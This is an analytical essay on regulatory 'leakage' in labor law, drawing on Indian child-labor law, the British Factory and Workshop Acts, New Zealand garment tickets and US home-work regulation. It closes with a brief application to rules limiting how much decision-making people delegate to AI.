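# When banned labor practices move instead of ending: subcontracting, home work and the informal sector, and what this implies for limits on AI delegation

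## What a labor limit covers, and how a practice can move outside it

Laws against child labor, long hours and low pay cover some workplaces but not others, and work forbidden in a covered workplace sometimes continues in an uncovered one. In India, a 1986 law barred employers in certain trades from using children under fourteen, but exempted any workshop where a person worked with the help of his family. *The Indian Government's Role*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report on children in the silk industry, reports that some factory owners responded by contracting with adults who took the work home, where their children did it lawfully.

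Leakage is the part of a restricted practice that reappears outside a limit because of the limit. The Indian account illustrates leakage well but is weak evidence for it. Activists and labor inspectors reported a pattern in Varanasi silk weaving and in the match and beedi (hand-rolled cigarette) trades of Tamil Nadu, but nobody followed a particular factory's work into particular homes. *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2013) quoted the account and called it anecdotal. The account also describes some plainly illegal conduct, in which adults took in other people's children and told inspectors the children were their own. A 2016 amendment has since extended the ban to all jobs, though children may still help in a family business after school (IndiaSpend, *New Law Bans Child Labour--But Not In Family Firms, Farms*).

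### The parts of a limit

A labor limit has a forbidden practice, a responsible party, a coverage boundary and an inspector. The Parliament of India's *Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act, 1986*, as it stood before the amendment, had all four. The forbidden practice was employing a child under fourteen, or permitting one to work, in a listed occupation or in a workshop that carried on a listed process. The responsible party was whoever employed the child or permitted the work, and that person faced three months to a year in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, or both. Governments could appoint inspectors but did not have to.

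The coverage boundary is the line past which a rule does not apply. Legislators may draw it by place, size of firm, employment status, trade or territory. The Indian Act drew one boundary by trade, since it banned only listed work, and another by employment status, since it covered hired children but not children helping a parent.

The exemption covered work that an occupier did with his family's help, and the occupier was the person with ultimate control over the workshop. In a factory, that is the owner. In a home where a mother rolls beedis, it is most naturally the mother, even if a factory owner chose the product, set the price and will collect the goods. Moving the work into homes therefore shifted legal responsibility away from the business that ordered it. Something similar may have happened where the ban still applied. Human Rights Watch received reports, which it could not verify,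 that raids in Varanasi usually hit small weavers, often in debt themselves, and spared the traders who supplied them.

### Home work and the firms around it

Home work is paid production done in the worker's home for a business. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards, defined it somewhat more broadly in its *Home Work Convention, C177, 1996*. The Convention covers services as well as goods, regardless of who supplies the tools or materials. The work can be done at home or in any other premises the worker chooses, except the employer's workplace. The Convention excludes people independent enough to count as self-employed under national law, and employees who occasionally take their work home.

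An outworker is anyone who makes goods for a business away from its premises, at home or in a small shop. The giver-out is the business that hands work to outworkers or subcontractors and takes back the product. The Convention treats a giver-out as the employer even when it works through an intermediary. India's definition of the occupier had the opposite effect.

The arrangement is much older than the factory. Under the putting-out system, which flourished in Europe from the late Middle Ages until factories displaced it in the nineteenth century, a merchant delivered raw materials to households, which spun, wove, stitched shoes or filed lock parts. The merchant or an agent then collected the finished work and paid for it. The merchant had to buy materials but didn't need a building. The system was also partly a way to move work outside the town guilds' rules, which restricted who could make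 what in the city but had much less effect on rural households. Shanta Sinha, a former head of India's child-rights commission quoted by IndiaSpend, described contractors who still supply families with materials and pay piece rates for the finished goods they collect.

A subcontractor is a separate firm that does part of the work another firm has agreed to deliver. Subcontractors and outworkers often form a chain. *Development Trajectories of Firozabad Glass-Bangle Cluster* (Mittal, 2025) describes a chain in India in which 80 to 100 people handle a single bangle. A factory draws molten glass into a spiral and cuts it into rings, contractors carry the rings to homes and workshops for joining, and small decorating firms then send the bangles out to homes again.

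Much of this work belongs to the informal sector, meaning firms and jobs that are unregistered, exempt from labor law or in practice never inspected. The ILO estimated in *Working from home* (2021) that 90 percent of home-based workers in low- and middle-income countries work informally. A shell company, by contrast, may be registered, but it has little activity of its own and holds a contract, an asset or a liability for someone else.

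### What is not leakage

A forbidden practice can persist without moving outside the law's coverage, and the remedy depends on why it persists. In Kanchipuram, a silk town in Tamil Nadu, employers showed Human Rights Watch researchers the children working at their looms. One man whose family owned six looms said he had "no blood relationship" with his workers. These employers were openly violating a law that already applied to them, so widening the law would not have stopped them.

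Other work was always outside the limit. Mittal put the present workforce in Firozabad's bangle trade at about 250,000, of whom roughly 25,000 work in factories. The other 225,000 can't simply be attributed to India's ban on child labor in factories, because artisans made bangles at home before the first bangle factories opened between the world wars, and joining and decorating are still largely hand work. The figures also cover workers of all ages. Some child labor may have moved from Firozabad's factories into its homes after 1986, but a count of today's home workers can't establish that.

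Legislators presumably wanted employers to replace the banned labor lawfully, by hiring adults or buying machines. India's Central Silk Board promoted reeling machines that need no child labor, but they were costly and few producers used them. Replacement by adults can be hard to verify. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite a newspaper report from the 1990s about a beedi company's home workers, in which a mother and daughter recorded their output in a passbook bearing the name of a man who had died years before, so the company's records attributed their work to an adult.

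Some cases straddle these categories. After labor officials raided Varanasi's looms in the late 1990s, loom owners and traders tried to shift silk weaving to nearby villages, where inspectors seldom went, according to a government-sponsored study quoted by Human Rights Watch. The shift was leakage if the village weavers used their own children, because the family exemption applied. If they hired other people's children, the ban still applied and the shift was a better-hidden violation. The obvious answer to such violations is more inspectors in villages.

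### The leakage ratio

Climate policy has a measure for the same problem, because a carbon tax in one country may push production, with its emissions, into another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them. The version for labor is:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{rise in the practice outside the limit}}{\text{fall in the practice inside the limit}}$$

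Suppose a region has 1,000 children working in covered factories and 500 in exempt homes. Some years after a law takes effect, 200 work in the factories and 900 in the homes. The number in factories has fallen by 800 and the number in homes has risen by 400, so the ratio of the rise to the fall is 0.5.

That calculation assumes that both numbers would have stayed the same without the law, which is rarely a safe assumption. The ratio should count only the changes that the policy caused, as in the International Energy Agency definition that the Brussels research center CEESE quotes in *Carbon leakage*. Suppose home production was already shrinking and would have employed only 400 children by the later date. Then the law added 500 children to home production, and the ratio is 500/800, or 0.625. The number for the covered factories may need the same correction. If the factories were already buying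 machines and would have cut their child workers to 800 anyway, the law removed only 600 children from the factories, and the ratio rises to 500/600, or 0.83.

| Child workers at the later date had there been no law | Fall inside | Rise outside | Leakage ratio | Net reduction due to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 covered, 500 uncovered | 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 1,000 covered, 400 uncovered | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 300 |
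| 800 covered, 400 uncovered | 600 | 500 | 0.83 | 100 |

The observed counts are the same in every row. The rows differ only in the guess about what would have happened without the law, which changes the law's estimated net effect from 400 children to 100.

A ratio of 0 means that nothing moved. At 1, every case removed inside the limit has reappeared outside it, and the total is unchanged. Above 1, the law has increased the practice it was meant to reduce. This can happen in a model by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where families send children to work only until the household can subsist, so a ban that lowers children's wages puts more children to work. Between 0 and 1, the law still reduces the practice, though perhaps by too little to justify the law. In *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, Resources for the Future gave the example of a country that cuts 100 tons of emissions while another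 adds 95, and doubted that policymakers would find the net cut of 5 tons attractive.

The analogy with carbon is imperfect because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, while a child who helps at home for two hours is in a different position from one who works twelve-hour factory shifts. A ratio based on the number of children counts them equally. Counting hours helps, but it misses differences in danger. Home work is not reliably safer, since glue and dust in a home reach the whole household.

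The ratio is also undefined or misleading when the covered practice doesn't fall. If factories still employ 1,000 children and the number working in homes has risen from 500 to 700, the formula divides by zero. If the factory number has risen to 1,100, the formula gives −2, which looks like a benefit even though this is the worst outcome so far. The ratio is also unreliable when the fall is very small. If 10 fewer children work inside factories and 40 more work outside, the ratio is 4, but a slight miscount could halve or double it. In all these cases, the two changes are more useful reported separately than as a ratio.

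The larger difficulty is that counts miss many of the children. Karnataka's labor department reported 2,140 children in all hazardous work in the state, while Human Rights Watch cited estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 in silk production alone. If surveyors in the worked example found only half of the children working in homes, both before and after the law, they would record a rise from 250 to 450, and the measured ratio would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Hiding children inside the boundary also lowers the ratio, because it makes the fall there look larger. When Karnataka's labor commissioner led surprise inspections in 1998, factory owners kept the inspectors outside for 10 to 30 minutes, he assumed to let children out by the back door. A low measured ratio is therefore more suspect than a high one, unless surveyors began searching homes more thoroughly after the law passed, in which case the recorded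 rise may include children who were already working there.

Even the number of adults who work from home is uncertain. The ILO estimated that 260 million people did so in 2019, including the self-employed. But Nilsson, Mazumdar and Neunsinger, who edited a history of home-based work, think an accurate count is hard to get because many labor surveys omit such work or define it badly.

### Delegation limits

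A delegation limit is a rule that reserves some task or decision for people, or caps how much of it anyone may hand to AI. A legislature might require that a human official decide every refusal of a welfare claim. Such a rule has the same parts as a labor limit, and the practice it restricts could move outside it in the same way. An agency could buy its decisions from a contractor the rule doesn't mention, or a company could run the system through an affiliate abroad. The rule could also fail without the practice moving, through nominal human review, where a person formally approves an AI system's output without really examining it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argued that AI rules give firms reason to shift functions across organizational and national boundaries, so that harm falls in the regulated area and grows elsewhere. Paz offered no data for this. The labor record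 is useful here because people have tried to stop the same kind of escape for about two centuries, and some of them counted the results.

### Four steps for judging a limit

1. Find the boundary. Read the definitions and exemptions before the prohibition, and ask who would be the responsible party if the same work took place one step further from the business that wants it. Britain's Parliament had to confront this in 1867, when it extended factory regulation to small workshops.

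2. Estimate the pull across it. According to the ILO, home work persists where producers can split the work into discrete tasks, where the equipment is cheap, and where people are available to do it. Enforcement adds to the pull, because a firm that can safely break the law where it stands has no need to move. From 1997 to 2001 Karnataka collected about 210 rupees in fines for each child its inspectors found, roughly 1 percent of the sum the Supreme Court had ordered. At that price open violation is cheap. In the Varanasi area, where officials reported about 575 prosecutions in a little over five years, Human Rights Watch found work moving into homes.

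3. Measure what moved. A strong pull is not evidence of leakage. In climate policy, forecasts have usually given higher leakage than later studies found, as Resources for the Future noted. The measurement needs counts on both sides of the boundary, from before and after the limit, and a defensible estimate of what would have happened without it.

4. Choose a remedy that fits the finding. Open violation calls for inspection and penalties that cost more than compliance. For leakage, a legislature can redraw the boundary, or it can leave the boundary alone and follow the work back to the giver-out through buyer liability, a rule that makes the firm ordering the work answerable for violations by those who do it. It can also weaken the pull, for example by setting pay for home work high enough that moving the work saves little.

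## Finding where a law stops: the British Factory Acts and the small workshop

The British Factory Acts, beginning in 1802, limited the working hours of children and later of women, and set rules on sanitation and dangerous machinery. Until the 1860s they covered textile mills and a few related trades such as bleaching, dyeing and lace making. Parliament extended them to other manufacturing in 1864, 1867 and 1878, and each time it had to decide how small a workplace the law should cover. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) traces those decisions through statutes, official inquiries and inspectors' reports. Hutchins and Harrison firmly supported regulation, so the documents they quote are often more useful than their verdicts.

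### What the Children's Employment Commission found

In 1861 Lord Shaftesbury, who had led the campaign for a ten-hour day, asked the House of Lords for an inquiry into child labor in the trades the Acts did not cover. The government appointed the Children's Employment Commission, which worked from 1862 to 1866 and reported on one group of trades after another.

In hosiery, the knitting of stockings, the Factory Act covered only 4,063 of the about 120,000 people who worked in the trade directly or indirectly, or roughly 3 percent. The rest worked in warehouses, at hand-operated knitting frames in houses and small shops, or at home sewing up seams. Conditions in the houses were far worse than in the factories. Some children started work at three and a half. One witness described mothers who pinned small children to their knees late at night so that they would not fall over when slapped awake.

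As with Firozabad's bangle makers, most of the other 116,000 people can't be counted as leakage, because people worked at home before there were factories. Hosiery was still hand work when an earlier commission examined it in 1842, and steam-driven frames didn't arrive until 1846.

The commissioners faced the boundary problem most directly in Birmingham's metal trades, where large factories and tiny workshops did the same kind of work. Children in the workshops started younger and worked longer, with no regular limit on their hours. About 2,000 children under ten were at work in the town. The commissioners warned that a law covering only the factories would be unfair to factory owners and would reward the worse abuses in the workshops. They wanted the factory inspectors to cover workshops of every size, or local sanitary officers to do it if that cost too much. They thought children needed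 protection from their parents more than from anyone else, and they also proposed limits for children who worked at home for their parents.

### Reading the definitions

Parliament took much of this advice, but how far each Act reached depended on a few words in its definitions.

The Act of 1864 covered six trades, including pottery, match making and fustian cutting, in which workers slit the surface threads of a heavy cotton cloth to raise a pile. It counted any place where people "work for hire" in those trades as a factory. According to Hutchins and Harrison, this was the first factory bill to include a home industry, since many fustian cutters worked at home. But a cutter's own children usually worked without wages, so they were not working for hire. Baker, a factory inspector, reported in 1867 that a cutter who used only his own family could work all night, while a neighbor who employed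 one or two women had to stop at six in the evening. The cutters resented the difference. India's 1986 exemption for family workshops made nearly the same distinction.

In 1867 the UK Parliament passed two laws within a week. The *Factory Acts Extension Act 1867* covered larger workplaces, applying the factory rules wherever fifty or more people worked in a manufacturing process. The original bill set the threshold at 100, and members lowered it in committee. Paper, glass, tobacco, printing and bookbinding works counted as factories at any size.

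The drafters foresaw that a firm might divide sixty workers between two buildings to stay under the threshold, so the Act added together the workers at all premises that one occupier ran as a single business in the same town or parish. The total excluded workers employed by a separate master to whom the firm gave out work, and those at a second site in another town. For a business near the threshold, hiring or dismissing one person could change which rules applied.

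The UK Parliament's *Workshop Regulation Act 1867* covered smaller workplaces. It closed the fustian cutter's gap by counting people as employed "whether for Wages or not, under a Master or under a Parent", but it left another by defining a workshop as a place over which the employer had "the Right of Access and Control". A father had that right over his own kitchen, so the Act covered the children who worked for him there. A clothing firm had no such right over the lodgings of a woman who took its shirts home to sew, so her room was not the firm's workshop and the firm had no duties toward her under the Act. Hutchins and Harrison concluded that the definition left out outworkers, though they could not tell whether the drafters had meant it to.

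Neither gap is visible in the part of the law that sets the limits, such as the minimum age of eight and the ban on Sunday work. A reader can find a gap by testing one worker, such as the woman sewing shirts in her lodgings, against each definition, asking whether the place is a workshop, whether she is employed, and by whom. If an answer depends on something the business can arrange, such as who owns the room or how many people are in it, the business can choose whether the law applies.

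### A law that councils could ignore

On paper, the Workshop Regulation Act set the same working day for women and young people as the factory rules, ten and a half hours plus meals. But in a workshop they could work those hours at any time between five in the morning and nine at night. Factories had fixed closing times, so an inspector who found a woman at a machine at eight in the evening usually had proof of an offense. In a workshop, an officer had to prove when she had started, and the Act required no register of workers or posted hours. Parliament had already solved this problem in the textile mills in 1850 by fixing a standard working day.

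Local officers also had trouble getting into workshops. To enter one, an officer had to persuade a magistrate that there was reasonable cause to suspect an offense, so he needed some evidence before he could inspect. The resulting order lasted 48 hours. If he found an offense, the occupier faced a fine of at most £3 and the parent at most £1.

The Act left enforcement to town councils and similar local authorities, and most did not try to enforce it. Their members often owned workshops themselves. Sheffield, Paisley and Chichester refused. Liverpool, Birmingham and Bristol took no steps even after long discussion and offers of help from the factory inspectors. A manufacturer who sat on one local board told Baker that the board had threatened to dismiss any official who gave information about workshops. In February 1871 Charles Dalrymple, a member of Parliament, called the law "in many places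 altogether a dead letter", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Home Secretary replied that the factory inspectors could not take on all the workshops unless he appointed many more inspectors.

The town of Leek was an exception. Its Police Commissioners appointed a Mr. Farrow as inspector of workshops, and he sent Baker a monthly report that accounted for the school attendance of every child employed in a workshop. The same badly drafted Act applied in Leek and Sheffield, so its wording alone can't explain the failure elsewhere.

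Later in 1871 Parliament gave the factory inspectors responsibility for workshops anyway. The number of places under their control rose from 30,000 in 1867 to 110,000. The government added a grade of junior inspectors, but this was not enough. Inspectors neglected factories to make time for workshops, and complained that they found less regularity in nearly every factory they visited. Extending a law to more workplaces without funding enough inspection can therefore weaken its enforcement where it already applied.

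### The exemptions of 1878

A new commission reviewed the factory laws in 1876 and recommended factory hours for ordinary workshops, but it wanted to interfere as little as possible with families working at home. The UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* largely followed this advice. It abolished the fifty-worker line and, for most trades, defined a factory as a place that used steam, water or other mechanical power. It divided workshops into several classes with different rules.

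| | Ordinary workshop | Workshop with nobody under 18 | Family workshop in a home, without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's hours on weekdays | 12-hour period ending at 6 or 7 p.m., with 1.5 hours for meals | Any time from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., with 4.5 hours off | No limit |
| Hours for ages 14 to 17 | Same as women | None employed | Any time from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., with 4.5 hours off |
| The Act's rules on cleanliness and overcrowding | Yes | No | No |
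| Hours posted on the wall | Yes | No | No |
| Inspector's entry | Any reasonable time | Any reasonable time | Needs consent or written authority |
| Highest fine per worker, by day | £3 | £3 | £1 |

Women could work the same total hours in the first two columns, but only the ordinary workshop had a closing time that an inspector could check. An employer could move from the first column to the second by dismissing everyone under eighteen and notifying the inspector. Public health law still applied to the exempt workshops, but local authorities enforced it.

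Some work escaped the law altogether. The law did not treat a home as a workshop if the family plaited straw, made pillow lace or sewed gloves there, although the commissioners of the 1860s had found three-year-olds plaiting straw. It also exempted home work that was irregular and did not provide the family's main income, but an inspector could hardly check either condition in a household he had no right to enter. For fustian cutting, the 1878 Act kept the phrase "work for hire", so a cutter who used only his own family still escaped the factory rules.

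The Act also kept the test of the employer's access but widened it slightly to access "or" control. In 1898 an official committee on dangerous trades tried to apply it to Sheffield's file cutters, who worked amid lead dust. Shed owners rented out workbenches individually. Some women rented their own bench, while others worked for a person who had rented one for them. The Secretary of State ruled that the workshop law applied only where somebody in the shed employed somebody else. Two women could therefore cut files for the same firm in the same dusty room, and the law would protect only the one with an employer present. The committee thought this likely to bring the law into ridicule.

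A special inspection of London's East End in 1884 showed the effect of these exemptions. Three inspectors visited 1,478 workshops, many of them rooms in dwelling houses. They had no jurisdiction over 724, and in another 387 they had no power over sanitary conditions. They could enforce the full law in about a quarter of the workshops, though 907 of the 1,478 needed improvements. The social reformer Sidney Webb added in *The Regulation of the Hours of Labour* that the smallest places were often the worst and the hardest to find.

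### When work moves

A gap in the law gives a business an opportunity, but using it may cost more than obeying the law. A business gains by moving work outside a limit when

$$\text{compliance cost avoided} > \text{added cost of working outside} + \text{expected penalty}$$

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. It was zero where work outside the limit was lawful, as most home work was, and close to zero where the work remained illegal but enforcement was weak. If an employer had one chance in a hundred of paying the £3 fine of 1867, the expected penalty was about 7 pence.

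Suppose a garment costs 10 to make in a factory and 11 in homes, and a new rule adds 2 to the factory's cost. The factory garment now costs 12, so the business saves 1 by moving the work into homes. Now suppose steam power cuts the factory's cost to 8 before compliance. With the rule, the garment costs 10 to make in the factory, which is still less than 11, so moving the work would no longer save money.

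| Factory cost before the rule | Home cost | Added cost of working at home | Compliance cost avoided | Where the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Moves from factory to home |
| 8 | 11 | 3 | 2 | Stays in the factory |
| 10 | 9 | −1 | 2 | Already at home before the rule |

In the last row, the law did not move the work into homes, and repealing the law would not bring it back. This row is the easiest to misread, because an investigator who arrived after the law would find cheap, unregulated work in homes, just as in the first row.

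The same arithmetic suggests that rules for homes need not be as strict as rules for factories. In the first row, a looser rule that added 1.5 to the cost of home production would reduce the saving from 2 to 0.5. That is less than the added cost of 1, so the work would stay in the factory. The Workshop Act of 1867 could in principle have worked this way, but a rule raises costs only if someone enforces it.

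Cotton spinning resembled the case in the second row. A steam engine in a mill turned hundreds of spindles at once, so a family with a spinning wheel could not make yarn nearly as cheaply. The Acts regulated spinning more tightly than almost any other trade, but spinning stayed in the mills.

Sewing was different because a sewing machine fit in a bedroom and needed no engine. Hand labor was also cheap. One witness told the Children's Employment Commission that many kinds of hand sewing still cost less than machine work, and that the spread of steam power would "depend altogether on the price and supply of outdoor labour". There were some clothing factories, including an army clothing works with over a thousand employees. But for much of the trade, having work done outside a factory added little to its cost or even lowered it, so even a light rule could push more work into homes, where much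 of it was already done.

The O'Conor Don, an Irish politician on the 1876 commission, used similar reasoning to oppose further limits on women's hours in workshops. He argued that factory work was tied to machinery, while dressmaking, tailoring and glove making could move to homes "with the greatest facility". Hutchins and Harrison replied that most factory goods also pass through stages that need no machine, such as the mending of lace and the finishing of stockings. They were right. A stocking factory can keep the knitting and send out the seaming, so the condition should be applied to each stage of production separately.

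### Did the Acts create sweating?

In the 1880s the public became aware of "sweating". The economist John Hobson, in *Problems of Poverty*, traced the word to journeymen tailors. When tailoring houses began giving out work to men who sewed at home for very long hours, the tailors who kept fixed hours on the premises called these men "sweaters". Later a "sweater" was a subcontractor who took in such work and hired others to do it, and eventually "sweating" meant any employment in which people were badly paid and overworked. A House of Lords committee began an inquiry in 1888 and heard more than twenty definitions. Its final report in 1890 settled on three evils: earnings barely enough to live on, almost endless hours, and conditions that endangered the workers and the public.

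Sweating existed in the clothing trades before the Factory Acts covered them, which suggests that the Acts did not cause it, even though it flourished in exactly the places they did not reach. Charles Kingsley's novel *Alton Locke* attacked sweating in the tailoring trade in 1850, seventeen years before any Factory Act covered tailors. Before the clothing trades came under the law, the Children's Employment Commission also found seamstresses working on their own account from five in the morning until eight at night.

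Hobson put a surplus of low-skilled workers first among the conditions for sweating. Shirt making needed little skill and no capital, and married women took it up to add to their husbands' irregular wages. Some of the worst-paid cleared 3 to 5 shillings a week, when Hobson put the average working woman's wage at about 15. At those rates, a business would have used home workers even if no law had regulated factories.

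The Lords committee did not blame the Acts for sweating in the boot trade either. Its summary of the evidence listed machinery and the finer division of labor it brought, immigration, foreign competition, dealers who played small producers against each other, and competition among small masters. Hobson complained that this list mixed causes with symptoms. Immigration can't have been the main cause in boots, at least in London, where foreigners made up 16 percent of the trade in four typical parishes in 1887. Some witnesses also accused the trade unions of driving work out of the factories and into homes. If they were right, a union rule had the same effect as a factory law in the first row of the table, because it raised costs in factories and employers could cheaply move the work elsewhere.

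The 1876 commission also stated directly that the looser law for workshops moved some work, because it "causes the larger establishments to farm out work among the smaller", where conditions were worse. The commission expected strict limits on overtime in dressmaking and similar trades to push even more work into the workers' bedrooms. I give this testimony some weight because the commissioners had heard from inspectors who dealt with both kinds of workplace. But the factory owners who complained had an interest in seeing their smaller competitors regulated, and the commission gave no count of the work that moved.

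The evidence about children is even weaker. Redgrave, one of the chief inspectors, described factories that had to stop at six and send their child workers to school, next to workshops whose owners had never heard of such rules. He was reporting a difference in conditions, and none of the inspectors' reports that Hutchins and Harrison quote describes children moving from the factories to the workshops.

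So the Acts did not create sweating, though they probably added to it in trades where factory and home costs were close. No one knows how much, because the inspectors could not find all the workshops, let alone count the people in them.

### Did regulation push work into factories?

Hutchins and Harrison believed that factory law could move work in the opposite direction. A minimum air space or a limit on hours would close the worst workshops, whose owners survived only by overworking people in bad rooms. Customers would still want as many coats and nails as before, so the orders would go to better-run businesses, where the displaced workers could find jobs.

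Pottery offers some support, because the 1864 Act covered hired workers in potteries of every size, so a master could not escape it by staying small. Many manufacturers had opposed the Act, but one wrote in 1867 that nineteen-twentieths of them would now be unwilling to part with it. Some potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had already replaced boys with steam power before the Act, which suggests employers had an alternative to child labor when they needed one. It also means the Act did not cause all of the change.

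The Birmingham example is less convincing. Joseph Chamberlain, a manufacturer there, told the 1876 commission that women's wages had risen by perhaps 20 to 25 percent over the decade in which Parliament extended the limits to the town's main trades. Hutchins and Harrison took this as evidence that regulation had not reduced the demand for women's work. But Birmingham, like some other towns, took no steps to enforce the Workshop Act before 1871, so its many small workshops were barely regulated for part of that decade.

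The two views of regulation are compatible because they describe laws with different boundaries. Suppose compliance costs a factory 2 per garment and a small workshop 3, since the workshop spreads the cost of a ventilating fan or a larger room over fewer garments. If inspectors enforce the law in both, the workshop pays 1 more per garment than the factory, and orders move to the factory. If the law exempts the workshop, the factory pays 2 more per garment, and orders move to the workshop. In 1878 Parliament applied the law to small workshops that hired children, exempted many that did not, and set the loosest rules for families working at home. Later Acts required firms to list their outworkers, but Parliament did not set minimum pay in any sweated trade until the Trade Boards Act of 1909.

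## Home work: inspect it, set its pay or prohibit it

The Workshop Regulation Act of 1867 did not protect a woman who sewed shirts at home, because the firm that supplied the cloth had no control over her room. To protect her, a legislature can license and inspect homes, make the firm pay her as much as a factory worker, or forbid it to send the work out. Of the three, bans have probably moved the most work into factories. They have also deprived some families of income, and the exemptions meant to reduce that loss became a way to evade the ban.

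### Licensing and inspecting homes

After a decade of labor disputes, cigar manufacturers in New York moved work from large shops into tenement houses in search of more docile workers, according to Skinner's *Industrial Home Work Under the National Recovery Administration* (1936). The state began with a ban in May 1884, when the legislature made it a crime to make cigars on any tenement floor where somebody lived. Two days later the police arrested a cigar maker named Jacobs, who worked in one room of the home he shared with his wife and two children.

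The state's highest court struck down the law in 1885. Judge Earle, in *In re Jacobs*, wrote that it took away Jacobs's liberty and property without protecting anyone's health. Much of his reasoning concerned where the law applied. It covered only cities of more than 500,000 people, which meant New York and Brooklyn, and only buildings that housed more than three families. It also exempted first floors with a cigar store, where there would be more tobacco than elsewhere. If tobacco endangered tenants, Earle saw no reason to protect four families but not three. A man could become a criminal because another family had moved into his building. Drafters often narrow a ban to make it acceptable, but the gaps can persuade a court that the law does not serve its stated purpose.

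For nearly thirty years no state tried again to stop people from manufacturing in their own homes. By 1904 twelve states regulated the work instead, through permits, registers of workers and sanitary inspections. Some also barred anyone outside the family from working in a tenement home. Skinner credited these laws, stricter factory inspection and building codes with greatly reducing the number of tenement sweatshops, where a contractor or a family brought in outsiders. The home work laws did much less for families who worked alone. In most states a license showed little more than that the rooms were clean and free of infectious disease, and a family could hold one while working until midnight for a few cents an hour.

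Inspectors also missed a great deal. *Industrial Home Work* (Brown, 1930), a US Women's Bureau bulletin, reported that New York had more than 21,500 home workers in licensed houses in the year to June 1927. Inspectors found 175 children under sixteen working illegally that year. In 1923, investigators for a state commission had visited 2,169 home-working families and found children at work in about 360 of them. The years differ, but the commission visited only a sample of families and still found at least about twice as many working children, which suggests that inspectors missed most of the child labor.

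A state's license law also applied only within that state. If a New York manufacturer sent work to a family in another state, New York's rules did not cover the family and the other state's rules did not cover the manufacturer. By the 1930s, city firms were sending more and more home work to farm states that had no law on it.

New York returned to prohibition in 1913, after a commission set up in response to the Triangle factory fire condemned home work. The legislature banned the making of food, dolls and children's clothing in tenements. This time the state's intermediate courts upheld the law, because those goods had an obvious connection with public health. The commission had suggested adding more products over time, but the legislature did not. A decade later the state's industrial commissioner agreed that all tenement manufacturing should end, but said it had become too entrenched to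 abolish at once.

### New Zealand's tickets

New Zealand regulated the garments rather than the rooms where they were made. Its *Factories Act 1894* required any factory owner who gave out piecework to private homes or unregistered workshops to put a printed ticket, at least two inches square, on every garment made there. A shopkeeper who sold such a garment without its ticket faced a fine of up to £10, and anyone who deliberately removed a ticket before sale faced up to £20. The factory owner also had to record each outworker's name, address, output and pay.

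Under these rules, anyone who issued cloth to home workers to make up into goods for sale counted as a factory occupier, so merchants could not escape the duty by owning no factory. The duty fell on whoever issued the cloth, regardless of who controlled the workplace, which the British Act of 1867 had failed to achieve. It was also easier to enforce, since an inspector can examine a shirt in a shop without entering anyone's home.

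According to *Sweated Industries*, a pamphlet about a 1907 exhibition in Christchurch, nobody ever needed the tickets, which stated that a garment had not come from a registered factory. Sellers assumed customers would suspect that a ticketed garment came from a fever-ridden home, so the ticket was in effect a ban. The pamphlet described the labor department's own exhibit, so it was hardly neutral, and it gave no count of home workers. But the head of the department had also reported in 1896 that the tickets had practically stopped home manufacture of clothing.

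Some families lawfully avoided the ticket by registering their homes as factories. The 1894 Act counted two people working together as a factory, where the earlier law had required three, so a mother and daughter could register and sew without tickets. Registration gave inspectors the right to enter. Unusually, avoiding the ticket brought these workers under the law's coverage. Home work survived in New Zealand on similar terms, and in 1947–48 the government issued 784 licenses for it.

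The ticket relied on buyers' fear of infection. A label showing only that the seamstress earned very little might not have had the same effect.

### Setting the pay

Pay rules are meant to remove the saving that leads employers to send work into homes. Britain's Trade Boards Act of 1909 created boards of employers, workers and neutral members to set minimum rates, at first in ready-made tailoring, paper box making, lace finishing and chain making. The rates covered home workers, and the Act treated a trader who gave out work to them as their employer.

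Chain making was the most encouraging case. Around Cradley Heath, west of Birmingham, women hammered small chain at forges in backyard workshops. In 1910 the board set a minimum of 2½ pence an hour, or 11 shillings and 3 pence for a 54-hour week, about double what many of the women had earned. The Act let workers agree in writing to lower rates for the first six months, and some employers pressed the women to sign. The women won the new rate only after a stoppage of about ten weeks. The economic historian R. H. Tawney, who studied the trade in 1914, found that pay had risen without the unemployment opponents had predicted.

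The trade was unusually easy to police because it was concentrated in one district, made fairly standard goods and had an organized workforce by the end of 1910. Tailoring had none of these advantages, and its home workers seem to have gained less reliably.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Firms pay home workers by the piece, so someone has to convert an hourly minimum into a piece rate:

$$\text{piece rate} = \text{hourly minimum} \times \text{hours needed per piece}$$

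If the minimum is 40 cents an hour and a skilled factory hand finishes a piece in 6 minutes, the piece rate comes to 4 cents. A home worker who needs 10 minutes then earns 24 cents an hour, although the firm can cite the factory timing to justify the rate. The test under the British Act was whether the rate would yield the minimum to an "ordinary worker", and people could easily disagree about who was ordinary.

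American embroidery firms had this problem. In *Gemsco, Inc. v. Walling*, a Supreme Court decision on home work, Justice Rutledge (1945) cited a federal review of 211 firms. Eighty set home workers' rates by arbitrary estimate, 73 by timing a worker in the factory, and only 40 by timing home workers. Patterns also changed constantly. One lace-cutting firm handled 300 designs in six months, each with its own piece rate.

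A broader test came under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, when American industries drew up codes setting minimum wages and maximum hours. Most codes that still allowed home work defined "employee" broadly enough to give home workers the same minimum as factory workers. In 1934 the Women's Bureau and the Children's Bureau visited 1,473 home-working families in 28 industries under such codes. Skinner reported that 55 percent of the chief home workers who gave their hourly earnings had made less than 10 cents an hour in the previous week. Some firms had raised the rate per article and then demanded more work on each one.

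In most of these industries nobody was trying to enforce equal pay, so the survey mainly shows what happens when a rule isn't enforced. Lace is the fairer test, because the body that administered the lace code did try. The code's minimum was 32½ cents an hour, but 57 percent of the home workers still earned less than 20 cents.

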